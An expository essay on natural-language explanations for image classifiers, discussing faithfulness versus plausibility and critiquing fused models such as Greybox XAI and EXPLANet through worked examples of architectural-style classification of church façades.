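# Natural-language explanations for image classifiers, and why fused models fall short of human language

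## Image classifiers and what counts as explaining them

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a bird's species or a church façade's architectural style. The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn their parameters, often many millions of numbers, from labelled pictures. A person cannot tell from these numbers why a network classified one façade as Gothic and another as Baroque. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain such decisions.

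A natural-language explanation gives the reason for a classifier's decision in ordinary words. Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt (2020), in *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models*, recommend this form because people with no background in mathematics or engineering can read it. But an explanation can be easy to read and still give the wrong reason, or it can give the correct reason in words that no person would use. Both problems arise from how a classifier computes its answer.

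### From a picture to a score

The first and much larger part of a neural image classifier turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the feature vector. The last layer holds a list of the same length for each class, called the class weights. For each class, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The classifier then picks the class with the highest total. Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, write this as argmax(f · W), where f is the feature vector and W is the table of all the class weights. Once training ends, only the feature vector changes from image to image.

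An invented classifier with two classes and a feature vector of only three numbers shows the whole calculation:

| Position | Feature vector | Gothic weight | Product | Baroque weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | −1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | | | 2.1 | | 0.2 |

Gothic scores 2.1 and Baroque 0.2, so the predicted label is Gothic. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. This gives 87% for Gothic and 13% for Baroque.

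The table already gives a kind of explanation. The first number contributed 1.8 of the 2.1 Gothic points. The third raised both scores by 0.5, so it didn't affect the choice between the two styles. But the table has no label for the first number. Training produced it because it helped sort the pictures, and nobody chose it to mean "pointed arch". Real feature vectors contain hundreds or thousands of such numbers, and *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2026) starts from the premise that people can hardly interpret them.

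### Opaque, transparent and fused models

A person can follow the computation of a transparent model, or white box, but not that of an opaque model, or black box. Deep neural networks are the standard example of opaque models. A logistic regression over a few named inputs is transparent, since it multiplies each input by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. A fused model, or grey box, is a classifier that combines the two kinds. Typically, a network scores a set of concepts (named properties of an image, such as "pointed arch") from the pixels, and a transparent model assigns the class from those scores. The colour names are not standard. Mariotti and colleagues use "gray box" for single models such as Bayesian networks, which a person can take apart but whose probabilistic reasoning most people find unintuitive.

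Transparency comes in degrees. Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022), in *Greybox XAI*, the paper behind one such fused model, rank three of them from the least to the most transparent:

- Algorithmic transparency: the user can understand the process by which the model gets from its input to its output.
- Decomposability: a person can also understand every part of the model, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, without additional tools.
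- Simulatability: the model is also small enough for a person to think it through as a whole.

The last layer of the façade classifier, taken by itself, has algorithmic transparency because it only multiplies and adds. It is not decomposable, because the 0.9 in the first position means nothing to a reader. If the three anonymous numbers were replaced with scores for "pointed arch", "broken pediment" and "bell tower", every part of the layer would have a meaning. The layer would also be simulatable, because a person can do the whole sum by hand with three inputs. With three thousand named inputs it would still be decomposable but not simulatable, because nobody could hold it all in mind.

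The three terms go back to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), though he used "algorithmic transparency" for properties of the training procedure, such as whether one can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that test no family of models is inherently transparent, and he points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies this classification to a range of models, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that they stay simulatable.

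Lipton also warns, in discussing decomposability, that the weights of a linear model depend on which other inputs the model has. For example, vaccination may show a positive or a negative association with the risk of flu, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A sentence based on the weight, such as "Vaccination raised the risk score", could therefore describe the model correctly but mislead readers about whether vaccination causes flu.

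### What a saliency map leaves open

A deep network has none of these degrees of transparency, so researchers usually explain its decisions by applying a separate method to the trained model. For image classifiers, this method usually produces a saliency map, which marks the regions of an image that most influenced the decision.

The best-known method, Grad-CAM, starts from the activation maps of one of the network's convolutional layers. Each map is a coarse grid that shows where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the class score would respond to a change in each map and weights the maps accordingly. It then adds them together, keeps only the positive values and stretches the result over the photograph as a heat map. Adding the maps together loses the information about content, because the heat map doesn't record which patterns produced it.

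Sammani and Deligiannis describe a classifier that labelled a photograph of a leatherback turtle "volcano". Heat maps from three methods of the Grad-CAM family showed at most that the main object in the picture had mattered, not whether its outline, texture or colour was responsible. A sentence generated by the researchers' own method mentioned a bright red glow, like that of lava, and from this they concluded that the classifier handles shifts in colour badly. Someone could test that conclusion by recolouring the photograph and running the classifier again, whereas the heat maps don't suggest any particular test.

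Even a perfectly sharp map would have this problem. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, observe that "snake body" and "scaly texture" cover almost the same pixels, so outlining a region cannot distinguish them. Bennetot and colleagues note that viewers fill in what the map leaves out from their own background knowledge, which introduces human bias. They also cite work that found some of the most used visual methods insensitive to the model and the data, which would mean that their maps have little to do with what the network learned. Lipton objects that the maps are unstable, since moving a single pixel may produce a very different one.

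### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on what people expect from an explanation in words, and drew four findings. His running example is an imaginary system that classifies pictures of arthropods by features such as legs, eyes, wings and stinger.

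When people ask why something happened, their question is usually contrastive, meaning they want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. Miller's imaginary user asks why the system labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and the answer is that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The lack of a stinger would not answer this question, since beetles have none either, and the third number in the façade example is useless in the same way. The stinger would be a good answer if the user had expected a bee. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that contrastive questions are also easier to answer, because a complete answer doesn't require knowing all the causes of the event.

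Explanations are also selective. In Miller's table, spiders and beetles differ in their number of legs, eyes and wings and in their type of eye, but the answer mentions only the legs. People rarely expect the complete cause of anything. They pick one or two causes out of many, and cognitive biases influence the choice.

Miller writes that probabilities "probably don't matter" in explanations. Truth and likelihood are still relevant in his view, but people find a probability or statistical regularity less satisfying than a cause, unless the cause behind the regularity is also given. "Gothic, with 87% probability" states how certain the classification is but not the reason for it. Classifiers slightly complicate this finding. When the user asks how the system knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider".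 That statistic describes the training data, but it is also the cause of the system's behaviour.

Finally, explanations are social. The explainer passes knowledge to someone else, usually in conversation, and adapts the explanation to what the listener seems to believe already. In Miller's example, a user objects that an octopus also has eight legs, and the system answers that it only classifies arthropods. That answer addresses this user's confusion, though it would not interest an entomologist.

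These findings imply that an explanation needs much more than correct grammar to be "close to human language." A grammatical sentence that lists forty parts of a building with a percentage for each is still far from anything a person would say. An explanation that fits the findings can also be incorrect. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that people may decide by one process and explain by another.

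### Faithfulness and plausibility

The literature describes this gap with two terms, faithfulness and plausibility. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the inner workings of the system and gives the real reasons for the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation appears to the user, so it varies with the reader. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) includes the audience in its definition of explainability, since what is clear to one person may be obscure to another. Faithfulness does not vary with the reader, because the grounds of a decision are the same whoever asks about them.

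A sentence can have either property without the other. Suppose that most of the Gothic churches in the façade classifier's training photographs stand under grey skies, and that the first number in its feature vector has come to track only how grey the sky is. The grey sky is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right class in the training data without being a good reason for it. Suppose the classifier then correctly labels a new photograph of a Gothic church taken on a dull day. "This is Gothic because it has pointed arches and a rose window" would satisfy an art historian, but the arches, though visible, had no effect on the score. "This is Gothic because the sky is grey" sounds absurd, but it correctly explains the score, and an engineer could learn from it that the classifier may fail on Gothic churches photographed under clear skies.

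Wojciechowski and colleagues point out that text explanations are easier to make plausible than to make faithful to the classifier. They give the example of image captions, which describe the picture convincingly but contain no information about how the classifier reached its decision. In 2016, Lipton raised a similar worry about systems in which a second model learns to reproduce people's explanations. He warned that people who tune explanations to satisfy subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce misleading ones that sound right. He compared this to hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

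### Measuring an explanation

An intervention test changes something mentioned in an explanation, either in the image or in the network, and checks whether the decision changes. If someone paints the sky blue in the photograph of the church, the first number might drop from 0.9 to 0.1. The Gothic score would then fall to 0.5 and the Baroque score would rise to 1.0, changing the decision from Gothic to Baroque. Painting over the arches would change neither score. Wojciechowski and colleagues had people cover parts of images with white rectangles and, in a separate experiment, switched off neurons inside the network. Yamauchi and colleagues moved the feature vector a small step in the direction described by a text and recorded how much the class score changed.

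Word-overlap scores such as BLEU count the short runs of words that a generated sentence shares with one or more sentences people wrote for the same case. Mariotti and colleagues describe BLEU and the related scores METEOR and ROUGE as quick, cheap and repeatable, but cite evidence that they do not correlate with human judgements of quality. The calculation does not involve the classifier, so the sentence about pointed arches would score well against an art historian's description.

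CLIPScore measures how well a sentence matches a picture, without needing a human-written sentence for comparison. It uses CLIP, a vision–language model (a model trained on images and text together), to turn the picture and the sentence into vectors in a shared space, then measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Yamauchi and colleagues object that scores of this kind mainly reward a text for describing visible content, and the arches are visible whether or not they influenced the classifier's decision.

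## Models that join a transparent part to an opaque one

A caption can mention the arches on a façade even if they did not influence the classifier. Fused models are meant to prevent this. A transparent model makes some or all of the decision, or at least runs alongside the network that does, and the explanation describes what the transparent model did. How much the explanation covers depends on how the two models are combined. They can handle different cases (routing), process the same case side by side (twin systems) or run one after the other (in series).

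### Routing

*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) starts from the idea that a black box can be the most accurate model overall but unnecessary for many individual cases. Every input therefore goes to an interpretable model first, and the black box handles only the inputs that the interpretable model can't classify.

They built two versions, both for yes-or-no questions. In the rule version, an input that satisfies any rule in a positive set gets a "yes", one that satisfies only rules in a negative set gets a "no", and one that satisfies none goes to the black box. The linear version computes a weighted sum of the input's features and compares it with two thresholds. One linear model uses the words in a Yelp review of a doctor to predict whether readers have voted the review useful. A sum of at least 0.82 means "useful" and a sum of at most 0.16 means "not useful". Reviews with sums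 in between go to XGBoost, a large collection of decision trees that serves as the black box.

Training the rule version means searching for the rules R that minimise

error(R) + α₁ · complexity(R) − α₂ · transparency(R).

Complexity is the total number of conditions in the rules. "Transparency" here means the share of inputs that the interpretable model handles, which differs from Lipton's use of the term. Raising α₂ shifts more cases to the rules, and raising α₁ keeps the rules short. The search requires the black box's predictions but no knowledge of its internals.

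On survey data for predicting juvenile delinquency, two rules decided 80.0% of the test cases, and the hybrid reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for XGBoost alone. On census data for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, two rules decided 71.6% of the cases, and the hybrid reached 85.0% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the black box. On two other tabular datasets, though, accuracy fell steadily as the interpretable model took over more cases.

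When a rule makes the prediction, the rule itself is an exact explanation. One of the census rules predicts a lower income for anyone aged 41 or under who has no capital gains, works fewer than 40 hours a week and is not married to a civilian spouse, and the prediction depends on nothing else. The hybrid gives no explanation for predictions made by the black box. Wang and Lin suggest applying a separate explanation method to those cases, which are probably also the harder ones, where readers have the most reason to want an explanation.

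Their experiments used tables and text, not images. Unlike a word in a review, a pixel has no meaning by itself, so someone would have to turn a photograph into named properties before using such a model on it.

### Twin systems

A twin system leaves the decision entirely to the network, so accuracy stays the same. Bennetot and colleagues cite Keane and Kenny (2019), who paired a neural network with a nearest-neighbour model, which stores past cases and looks up the ones most like a new case. Two cases count as similar if they agree on the features the network weights most heavily. The retrieved cases serve as the explanation.

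For the façade classifier, the answer to "Why Gothic?" would be a few training photographs of Gothic churches. Such an answer needs no vocabulary of parts, but because it isn't in words, the viewer has to work out what the photographs have in common. If the classifier relied on grey skies, the retrieved photographs would probably all show grey skies, but they would also show pointed arches, which an art historian would be more likely to notice.

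Bennetot and colleagues also require an explanation to be "intrinsic", meaning it depends only on elements of the model that made the prediction. They give LIME as an example of a method that fails this requirement, because it fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input and then explains the simple model. A twin system comes closer because it reuses the network's weights, but its search for neighbours plays no part in the prediction.

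### Greybox XAI step by step

Bennetot and colleagues write their series model, Greybox XAI, as f(x) = h(g(x)), where x is the picture, g is the opaque network that finds the parts and h is the transparent classifier that assigns the class. The classifier h receives only the list of parts, z = g(x), so its weights fully explain the step from parts to class. However, Bennetot and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot explain why the network found a particular part.

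For a photograph of a façade, the steps are:

1. DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network, labels every pixel either as belonging to an architectural part or as background.
2. The program discards parts that the network found with too little confidence. It turns the rest into a vector of zeros and ones with one position for each part in the vocabulary, where a 1 means that the part occurs somewhere in the picture.
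3. A logistic regression scores each style. Since the vector holds only zeros and ones, a style's score is the sum of its weights for the parts present, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
4. The program fills in a sentence template with the predicted style, the parts present and their weights. It can also lay the segmentation map over the photograph to show where the parts are.

Bennetot and colleagues report enough of the weights to follow one case by hand. Suppose the network finds a rounded arch, a lintelled doorway (one with a straight beam across the top) and a porthole, but nothing else:

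| Part | Baroque weight | Renaissance weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded arch | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Lintelled doorway | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Porthole | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The model classifies the building as Baroque. The template would give the explanation that the image represents a Baroque building because these three parts are present and the classifier links them to Baroque with weights of 0.13, 0.07 and 0.10. But art historians consider all three parts typical of both Baroque and Renaissance architecture, and Bennetot and colleagues concede that the building could just as well be Renaissance.

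A reader can also work out what would have changed the scores. An ogee arch (one with an S-shaped curve on each side) has a Renaissance weight of −0.38, so finding one would lower the Renaissance score from 0.06 to −0.32. The reader can therefore answer some of the contrastive questions Miller describes, such as which style the model would have predicted if the network had found a different part.

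The vector leaves out the number, size and position of the parts, so one pixel of "porthole" has the same effect as 3,000. This makes the model tolerant of some mistakes. In one photograph, the network missed five occurrences of a part but found others, so neither the prediction nor the explanation changed. In another, it found three parts that weren't there, and the model then predicted the wrong style and based its explanation on those parts.

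### Why the two parts learn separately

A neural network learns by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect it. In Greybox XAI, if the patch labelled "pointed arch" in the segmentation map grows slightly, the 1 in the vector remains a 1, so there is no gradient to pass back from the vector to the map. Training therefore cannot use an error in the predicted style to correct the segmentation network. Bennetot and colleagues train the regression on the parts that human annotators marked and the segmentation network on the photographs, and join the two only after fixing the weights of both.

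This requires training data that includes each image's parts as well as its class, whereas an ordinary classifier needs only images and classes. The annotators of the façade photographs drew boxes around the parts rather than exact outlines. Bennetot and colleagues treated every pixel inside a box as belonging to the part, and assigned pixels in overlapping boxes to the smallest box so that small parts inside large ones would not disappear. The network therefore produces square patches, which does no harm because the vector does not encode shape.

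Training the regression by itself also provides an early check on the vocabulary. If the regression did much worse with the correct parts than a network does with the photographs, the parts would not be enough to tell the classes apart well. Separate training also means that errors in the predicted style are not used to train the network, an advantage Bennetot and colleagues do not discuss. Those errors therefore cannot push the network's "pointed arch" output away from what the annotators marked.

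The segmentation network learns to label pixels correctly, but the regression uses only whether each part is present. If the network misses one small serliana, a group of three openings with an arch over the middle one, it mislabels few pixels. The image may still be misclassified, because the serliana has the highest Renaissance weight of any part, at 0.14. Bennetot and colleagues propose using the regression's weights in future to focus the segmentation network on the parts that matter most.

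### EXPLANet, the predecessor

Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues had already built a classifier in series, called EXPLANet, in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (2021). An object detector draws boxes around the parts it finds and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. EXPLANet adds up the confidences for each kind of part, and a small two-layer network assigns the class from the totals. Unlike the zeros and ones of Greybox XAI, these totals partly preserve the number of parts. They are also harder to read, since a middling total can come from a few confident detections or many doubtful ones.

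The two-layer network isn't transparent in the way a regression is, so Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues explain it with SHAP, a separate method that divides a prediction among the inputs. In their sample façade, the detector found no broken pediment (a gable with a gap in the middle). According to SHAP, this absence contributed −0.16 to Baroque and +0.14 to Renaissance. The output consists of such numbers and a graph of parts and styles. The researchers left text explanations for future work.

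They also tried to change the classifier so that its reasons would agree with those of art historians. During training, a procedure called SHAP-Backprop increases the detector's penalty when a part counts towards a style that the historians do not associate with it. With the best variant, the average number of disagreements on the façades fell from 0.93 to 0.55, and accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.2%. On a second dataset, of everyday objects, the same variant reduced the average only from 0.45 to 0.42, and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.3%.

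### How accurate the series models are

Bennetot and colleagues tested Greybox XAI on two datasets. MonuMAI holds about 1,500 photographs of façades in four styles (Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque), with boxes for 15 kinds of parts. PASCAL-Part covers animals, vehicles and household objects, and has more classes and more parts. They report these accuracies:

| Model | MonuMAI | PASCAL-Part |
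|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 96.48% | 90.85% |
| DeepLabv3+ as a direct classifier | 96.02% | 90.18% |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional network) | 95.69% | 90.12% |
| Greybox XAI | 94.04% | 88.30% |
| EXPLANet | 90.40% | 82.4% |

Greybox XAI is about 2.5 percentage points less accurate than DeiT-B, the best opaque model, on both datasets. The closest comparison is with DeepLabv3+ as a direct classifier, which is the segmentation network Greybox XAI uses, with a new last layer that outputs the class. Greybox XAI is about two points less accurate than this classifier, a fair estimate of the accuracy lost by passing everything through a list of part names.

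Greybox XAI's 3.6-point lead over EXPLANet is less certain. The EXPLANet figures are those that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues had published, so they apparently come from the earlier experiments, which used 1,092 façades and 14 kinds of parts and set aside a fifth of the images for testing. In those experiments a ResNet-101 reached only 84.9% on MonuMAI, nearly 11 points less than the ResNet-101 in the later comparison. Something other than the fused design evidently changed between the two papers, perhaps the data or the training, and it may account for some or all of the lead. The low ResNet-101 score also casts doubt on the earlier finding that EXPLANet was more accurate than an opaque classifier on the façades. On PASCAL-Part, EXPLANet was less accurate than ResNet-101 even in its own paper, at 82.4% against 87.2%.

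Given the annotators' parts instead of the network's, the logistic regression reaches 97.65% on MonuMAI, 3.6 points more than the full model. Imperfect detection of parts certainly causes some of the full model's errors, as the façade with the three nonexistent parts shows, but its share of them is unknown. Bennetot and colleagues don't state how they divided the photographs into training and test sets, or whether both figures refer to the same photographs. If the regression's score includes photographs it was trained on, it is too favourable. The difference may also come from only a few photographs. If the test set was a fifth of the 1,500, 3.6 points would be about eleven façades.

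Even with this reservation, the 97.65% suggests that fifteen part names contain almost everything needed to tell the four styles apart. But knowing which parts experts associate with each style is not enough. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tried an untrained classifier that added up the detected parts typical of each style, and it reached only 54.79%. One likely reason is that rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes make up 43% of the annotated parts in their data and count equally for Renaissance and Baroque. A trained model can learn which of the two styles has them more often.

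Bennetot and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their regression reasons as art historians do. They drew a link between a part and a style wherever the weight was positive, and obtained exactly the links in the experts' graph. This comparison depends only on the sign of each weight. The experts' link between the triangular pediment and the Renaissance therefore counts as full agreement, even though the pediment's weights are so small (0.03 at most) that Bennetot and colleagues call it almost useless for the prediction.

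In PASCAL-Part, the vocabulary fits the classes less well. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues used a version with 1,448 images, 20 classes and 44 parts, in which cars and buses have the same seven parts, including licence plate and window. A list of parts can separate them only if some parts tend to be visible on one and not on the other. "Leg" covers both human and animal legs. For boats, chairs and sofas, the only annotated part is the object itself, so the explanation for "boat" would be that the network had detected a boat.

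### Fused classifiers of 2025 and 2026

More recent classifiers that combine networks with symbolic logic tend to give their reasons as logical rules, without a weight for each part. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes one for vision transformers, which are networks that spread information about a concept over many internal values. Additional training makes only a few features active for each image, and the system converts the features into zeros and ones. A rule-learning algorithm then uses these values to produce a list of rules, which the classifier checks in order. One rule labels an image a bathroom if the network detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island.

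That rule is shorter and more readable than a list of weights, but few people would explain why a room is a bathroom by saying it has no stove. The rule may make sense only after earlier rules in the list have dealt with other kinds of rooms. The names are also less reliable than in Greybox XAI, where people labeled the objects before training. Here, a program names the features after they form, so a rule can be correct about a feature but wrong about what it represents.

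*Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) likewise requires someone to label a network's outputs before a reader can understand the learned formula. The task was to learn a logical formula over the contents of a 3 × 3 grid of images, and one version of the method found the completely correct formula in four of 30 training runs. The experiments also scored the extracted formulas by themselves. A rival method had performed about as well as another version of the new method, but it failed once its graded truth values were converted to plain true or false. A formula extracted from a network can therefore be readable without matching what the network computes.

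*Think-Verify-Revise* (2026) has a vision–language model write the rules. The model uses a few labelled examples to propose a rule in first-order logic, which can make statements about all the objects in a picture. A second network measures how well the rule fits the examples, and the vision–language model revises it in response. In tests on Sudoku grids made of images of handwritten characters, the system recovered valid Sudoku constraints for three sets of characters. The rules varied in form but were logically equivalent. They would be easy to put into ordinary English, such as "no symbol occurs twice in a row". However, architectural styles don't have exact rules like Sudoku's. Some Gothic churches have no ogee arch, and some façades mix parts from several periods.

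*Concept-RuleNet* (2025) combines rule-based image classification with a vision–language model. The system extracts visual concepts from images, forms logical rules from them and checks the rules against a new picture. The vision–language model classifies the picture directly, and a weight, λ, sets how much the rule-based prediction counts in the final result. With a low λ, a picture can satisfy a rule that has hardly any effect on the label, so a reader would need to know λ as well as the rule to judge whether the rule explains the decision.

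## Why the explanations of fused models fall short of human language

Greybox XAI is the easiest of these classifiers to examine, because its explanations come from one fixed template and Bennetot and colleagues give enough of the weights to check them. For the façade with a rounded arch, a lintelled doorway and a porthole, the template's output amounts to this:

> This is a Baroque building because it has a rounded arch, a lintelled doorway and a porthole, which the classifier links to Baroque with weights of 0.13, 0.07 and 0.10.

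An art historian looking at the same building might say:

> The openings don't tell you whether the building is Renaissance or Baroque, because both styles use round arches, straight-topped doorways and portholes. But the ornament piles up around the door, and a Renaissance architect would have kept that wall much calmer.

The weights are real, but the building and the historian are invented. The template explains only part of the difference between the two answers. The rest arises earlier, in the step from the photograph to the list of parts.

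### From the photograph to the list of parts

The explanations first lose the ornament around the door, because the vocabulary has no name for it. The fifteen names cover seven kinds of arch, three kinds of pediment, the serliana, the porthole, the lintelled doorway, the Gothic pinnacle and the Solomonic (twisted) column. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, who used all of these except the pinnacle, write that each part is supposed to be typical of one or two styles and nearly absent from the others. Such a list helps to sort façades by style but leaves out much of what a description needs. For example, the Baroque façade of the University of Valladolid has four gigantic columns, groups of sculpture representing the subjects taught there, and Spanish kings along the balustrade. The vocabulary has no word for sculpture or balustrades, and the only column it names is the twisted kind.

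The class labels are just as coarse. Each façade in the dataset is labeled only with its predominant style, so the classifier can't output "a Renaissance front with a Baroque doorway".

Next, the segmentation network finds the parts. Its map shows where the porthole is but not why the network labeled those pixels "porthole". If the network had learned to label every dark circle that way, including clock faces, the explanation would read the same.

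When the program reduces the map to zeros and ones, it keeps the nouns but loses "five portholes", "a huge doorway" and "above the door". The map still shows roughly where each part is, so a program could easily write "a porthole above the doorway". But the regression never received that information, so the phrase would describe the building correctly without being a reason for the classification.

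Finally, the regression adds up the weights, so a rounded arch adds 0.13 to the Baroque score whether it frames the main door or a window in the bell tower, and regardless of what else is on the façade. The historian's remark is about a relation between parts, because the ornament has to surround the door. The regression can use a relation only if the vocabulary has a name for it, as it does for the serliana with its three openings. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues considered adding spatial rules, such as that an arch is probably higher than a column, but left this for later because it required more help from architecture experts.

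### A near tie between two styles

The template gives the weights for the winning style only. A reader therefore can't see that Renaissance scored 0.06 against 0.30 for Baroque, or what that difference means. With only these two styles in the softmax, the probability of Baroque is

e^0.30 / (e^0.30 + e^0.06) = 1.350 / (1.350 + 1.062) ≈ 56%,

which leaves 44% for Renaissance. The calculation ignores intercepts, constants that a regression may add to the score of each class whatever the input. The equations that Bennetot and colleagues give for their regression contain none.

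It also ignores the other two styles. The weights are positive only where the experts link a part to a style, so these three parts can't raise the Gothic or Hispanic-Muslim score above zero. With all four styles included, the probability of Baroque is therefore between 31% and 56%. In either case, the model gives Baroque only 1.27 times the probability of Renaissance. Someone who had never seen the building could make a more confident guess from the dataset alone, because the version that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues used has 354 Baroque façades and 247 Renaissance ones, a ratio of 1.43 to 1. The later, larger version may have different proportions.

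The historian begins with the doubt between the two styles, and Miller found that people usually want this kind of contrast explained. The template does not include a competing style. A contrastive explanation would use the differences between the two styles' weights, which are 0.12 for the rounded arch and 0.06 each for the doorway and the porthole, so the arch accounts for half of Baroque's lead. Ranking the parts by their Baroque weights alone would put the porthole, at 0.10, close behind the arch and well ahead of the doorway, although the porthole and doorway contribute equally to the choice between these styles.

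People also select their reasons. *Human-friendly Explanations* recommends giving only one to three, even if the world is more complex. The template doesn't select, so a triangular pediment, which has almost no effect on any score, would take up as much of the sentence as a rounded arch. The template happens to meet the recommended limit here, and it will seldom exceed it by much on these façades, because the annotators marked only about four parts per photograph on average, sometimes several of the same kind. On a dataset with more kinds of parts in each picture, the sentence would get longer.

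The historian's reasons also differ in kind from the regression's. A weight of 0.13 summarises how often rounded arches and Baroque labels occurred together in the training photographs. Miller's survey found that people are dissatisfied with such regularities unless they also learn the cause. The historian gives a cause, the architect's taste, but the regression contains none.

Lastly, the historian says "straight-topped" because the listener might not know "lintelled". The historian would probably choose other words for a colleague, but the template produces the same sentence for a tourist, an art historian and an engineer.

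### Testing the three criteria

Bennetot and colleagues nevertheless consider such explanations good, by three criteria of their own: an explanation should be objective, intrinsic and valid.

They formally define an explanation as objective if it contains symbols or relationships, with the aim that most members of an audience should understand it in the same way. They compare a heat map over a rabbit, which one viewer may take to be about the head and another about the colour of the muzzle, with a sentence that names droopy ears, muzzle and fur. The sentence is clearly less open to interpretation. But every sentence contains symbols, so every sentence meets the definition, even one that mentions a serliana to readers who have never heard of one. Testing whether readers understand a sentence alike would require asking them, and the experiments involved no readers.

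The intrinsic criterion, which excludes anything from outside the model, holds exactly for the regression, because the template states its inputs and weights. But the sentence doesn't explain the whole classifier, because the first and larger part, the network, is opaque. The template obscures this by using the word "present", which turns the 1 that the regression received from the network for "porthole" into a claim about the building. The explanation was therefore false for the façade where the network found three parts that weren't there, even though it met the intrinsic criterion.

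Bennetot and colleagues also check Greybox XAI against a published definition of self-explaining models, which requires, among other things, that the prediction combine interpretable features with weights in a simple, additive way. Greybox XAI passes only because the detected parts count as interpretable features of the image in this check, regardless of how the network detected them.

The third criterion, validity, requires an explanation to resemble what an expert would give. In their example, "because it has droopy ears and long fur" is a valid explanation for classifying a picture as a rabbit, and "because it has a carrot" is not. But if most rabbits in the training photos were eating carrots and the classifier relied on the carrot, the invalid explanation would be the faithful one, as the grey sky was for the Gothic church. Bennetot and colleagues could reply that validity is meant to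 test the model, since a faithful but invalid explanation shows that the model is wrong for its purpose. That is a good use of the criterion, but it makes validity a property of the classifier. Someone who treats it as a property of the text can satisfy it by writing about ears, whatever the classifier did.

One of Bennetot and colleagues' photographs shows a milder form of this conflict. The network missed one kind of part on a Gothic façade, but the regression still classified the building correctly from two other kinds. They ask whether the explanation is complete without the missing part, and say that this is hard for a non-expert to judge. An expert might well want the part included, but adding it would make the explanation less faithful because the regression never received it.

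They define completeness as containing enough discriminating elements. Their example of an incomplete explanation is that rabbits come in different colours, which is true but doesn't identify a rabbit. The explanation for the three-part façade has the same fault because, according to the experts, none of its three parts distinguishes Baroque from Renaissance.

### What a graph edit distance of zero means

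Bennetot and colleagues base their claim of validity on the match between the regression's links and the experts' graph. The graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other, is zero. They conclude that the explanations are the same as those art historians would have given, provided the segmentation is correct.

Since only the sign of a weight matters here, the rounded arch's 0.01 for Renaissance counts as much as its 0.13 for Baroque. Suppose the façade in the example also has a triangular pediment. The experts link the pediment to Renaissance only, so the façade now has four parts typical of Renaissance and three typical of Baroque, and someone going by the experts' graph would choose Renaissance. But none of the pediment's weights is larger than 0.03 in either direction, so the Renaissance score can rise to 0.09 at most, and the Baroque score can't fall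 below 0.27. The regression still chooses Baroque, although its graph matches the experts' graph perfectly.

The untrained classifier that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues built directly from the experts' graph would also have a distance of zero, yet it misclassified nearly half of the façades, so two models can share a graph and decide very differently. The way the dataset was made also gave reason to expect some agreement. Art experts labelled the façades, and the vocabulary consists of parts that experts consider typical of particular styles, so a regression trained on those labels was likely to learn weights with the right signs.

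The distance that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues use for EXPLANet is more informative in one respect, because it compares the graphs image by image, but as they point out, it also ignores the strength of each contribution. Their results suggest that a model can disagree more with experts without classifying worse. Two variants of SHAP-Backprop raised accuracy on the façades from 86.8% to 88.6%, while the average number of disagreements rose from 0.93 to 1.16 and 1.09. The gain in accuracy amounts to about four façades in a test set of roughly 218 photographs, so it is weak evidence that disagreeing with the experts helps.

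### The case for the template

The template sentence describes the regression exactly, even if it sounds clumsy. Anyone with the weights and the list of parts can repeat the sum. Mariotti and colleagues note that templates are easier to control than other methods of generating text, though the sentences sometimes sound unnatural and lack variation. This control is valuable in an explanation because every word in the template has a known source in the model.

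The template also makes some mistakes easy to notice. If it mentions a porthole that isn't in the photograph, the reader knows the network was wrong, and the segmentation map shows where. A general remark about the building's Baroque character would give the reader much less to check.

The greatest advantage is that readers can get answers to questions the sentence doesn't address. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes simple models of complex systems as a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, because practitioners can use them to answer what-if questions and produce contrastive explanations without outside help. It also cautions that all models are wrong, though some are useful. That caution applies much less here, because the regression makes the decision itself rather than approximating another model that does.

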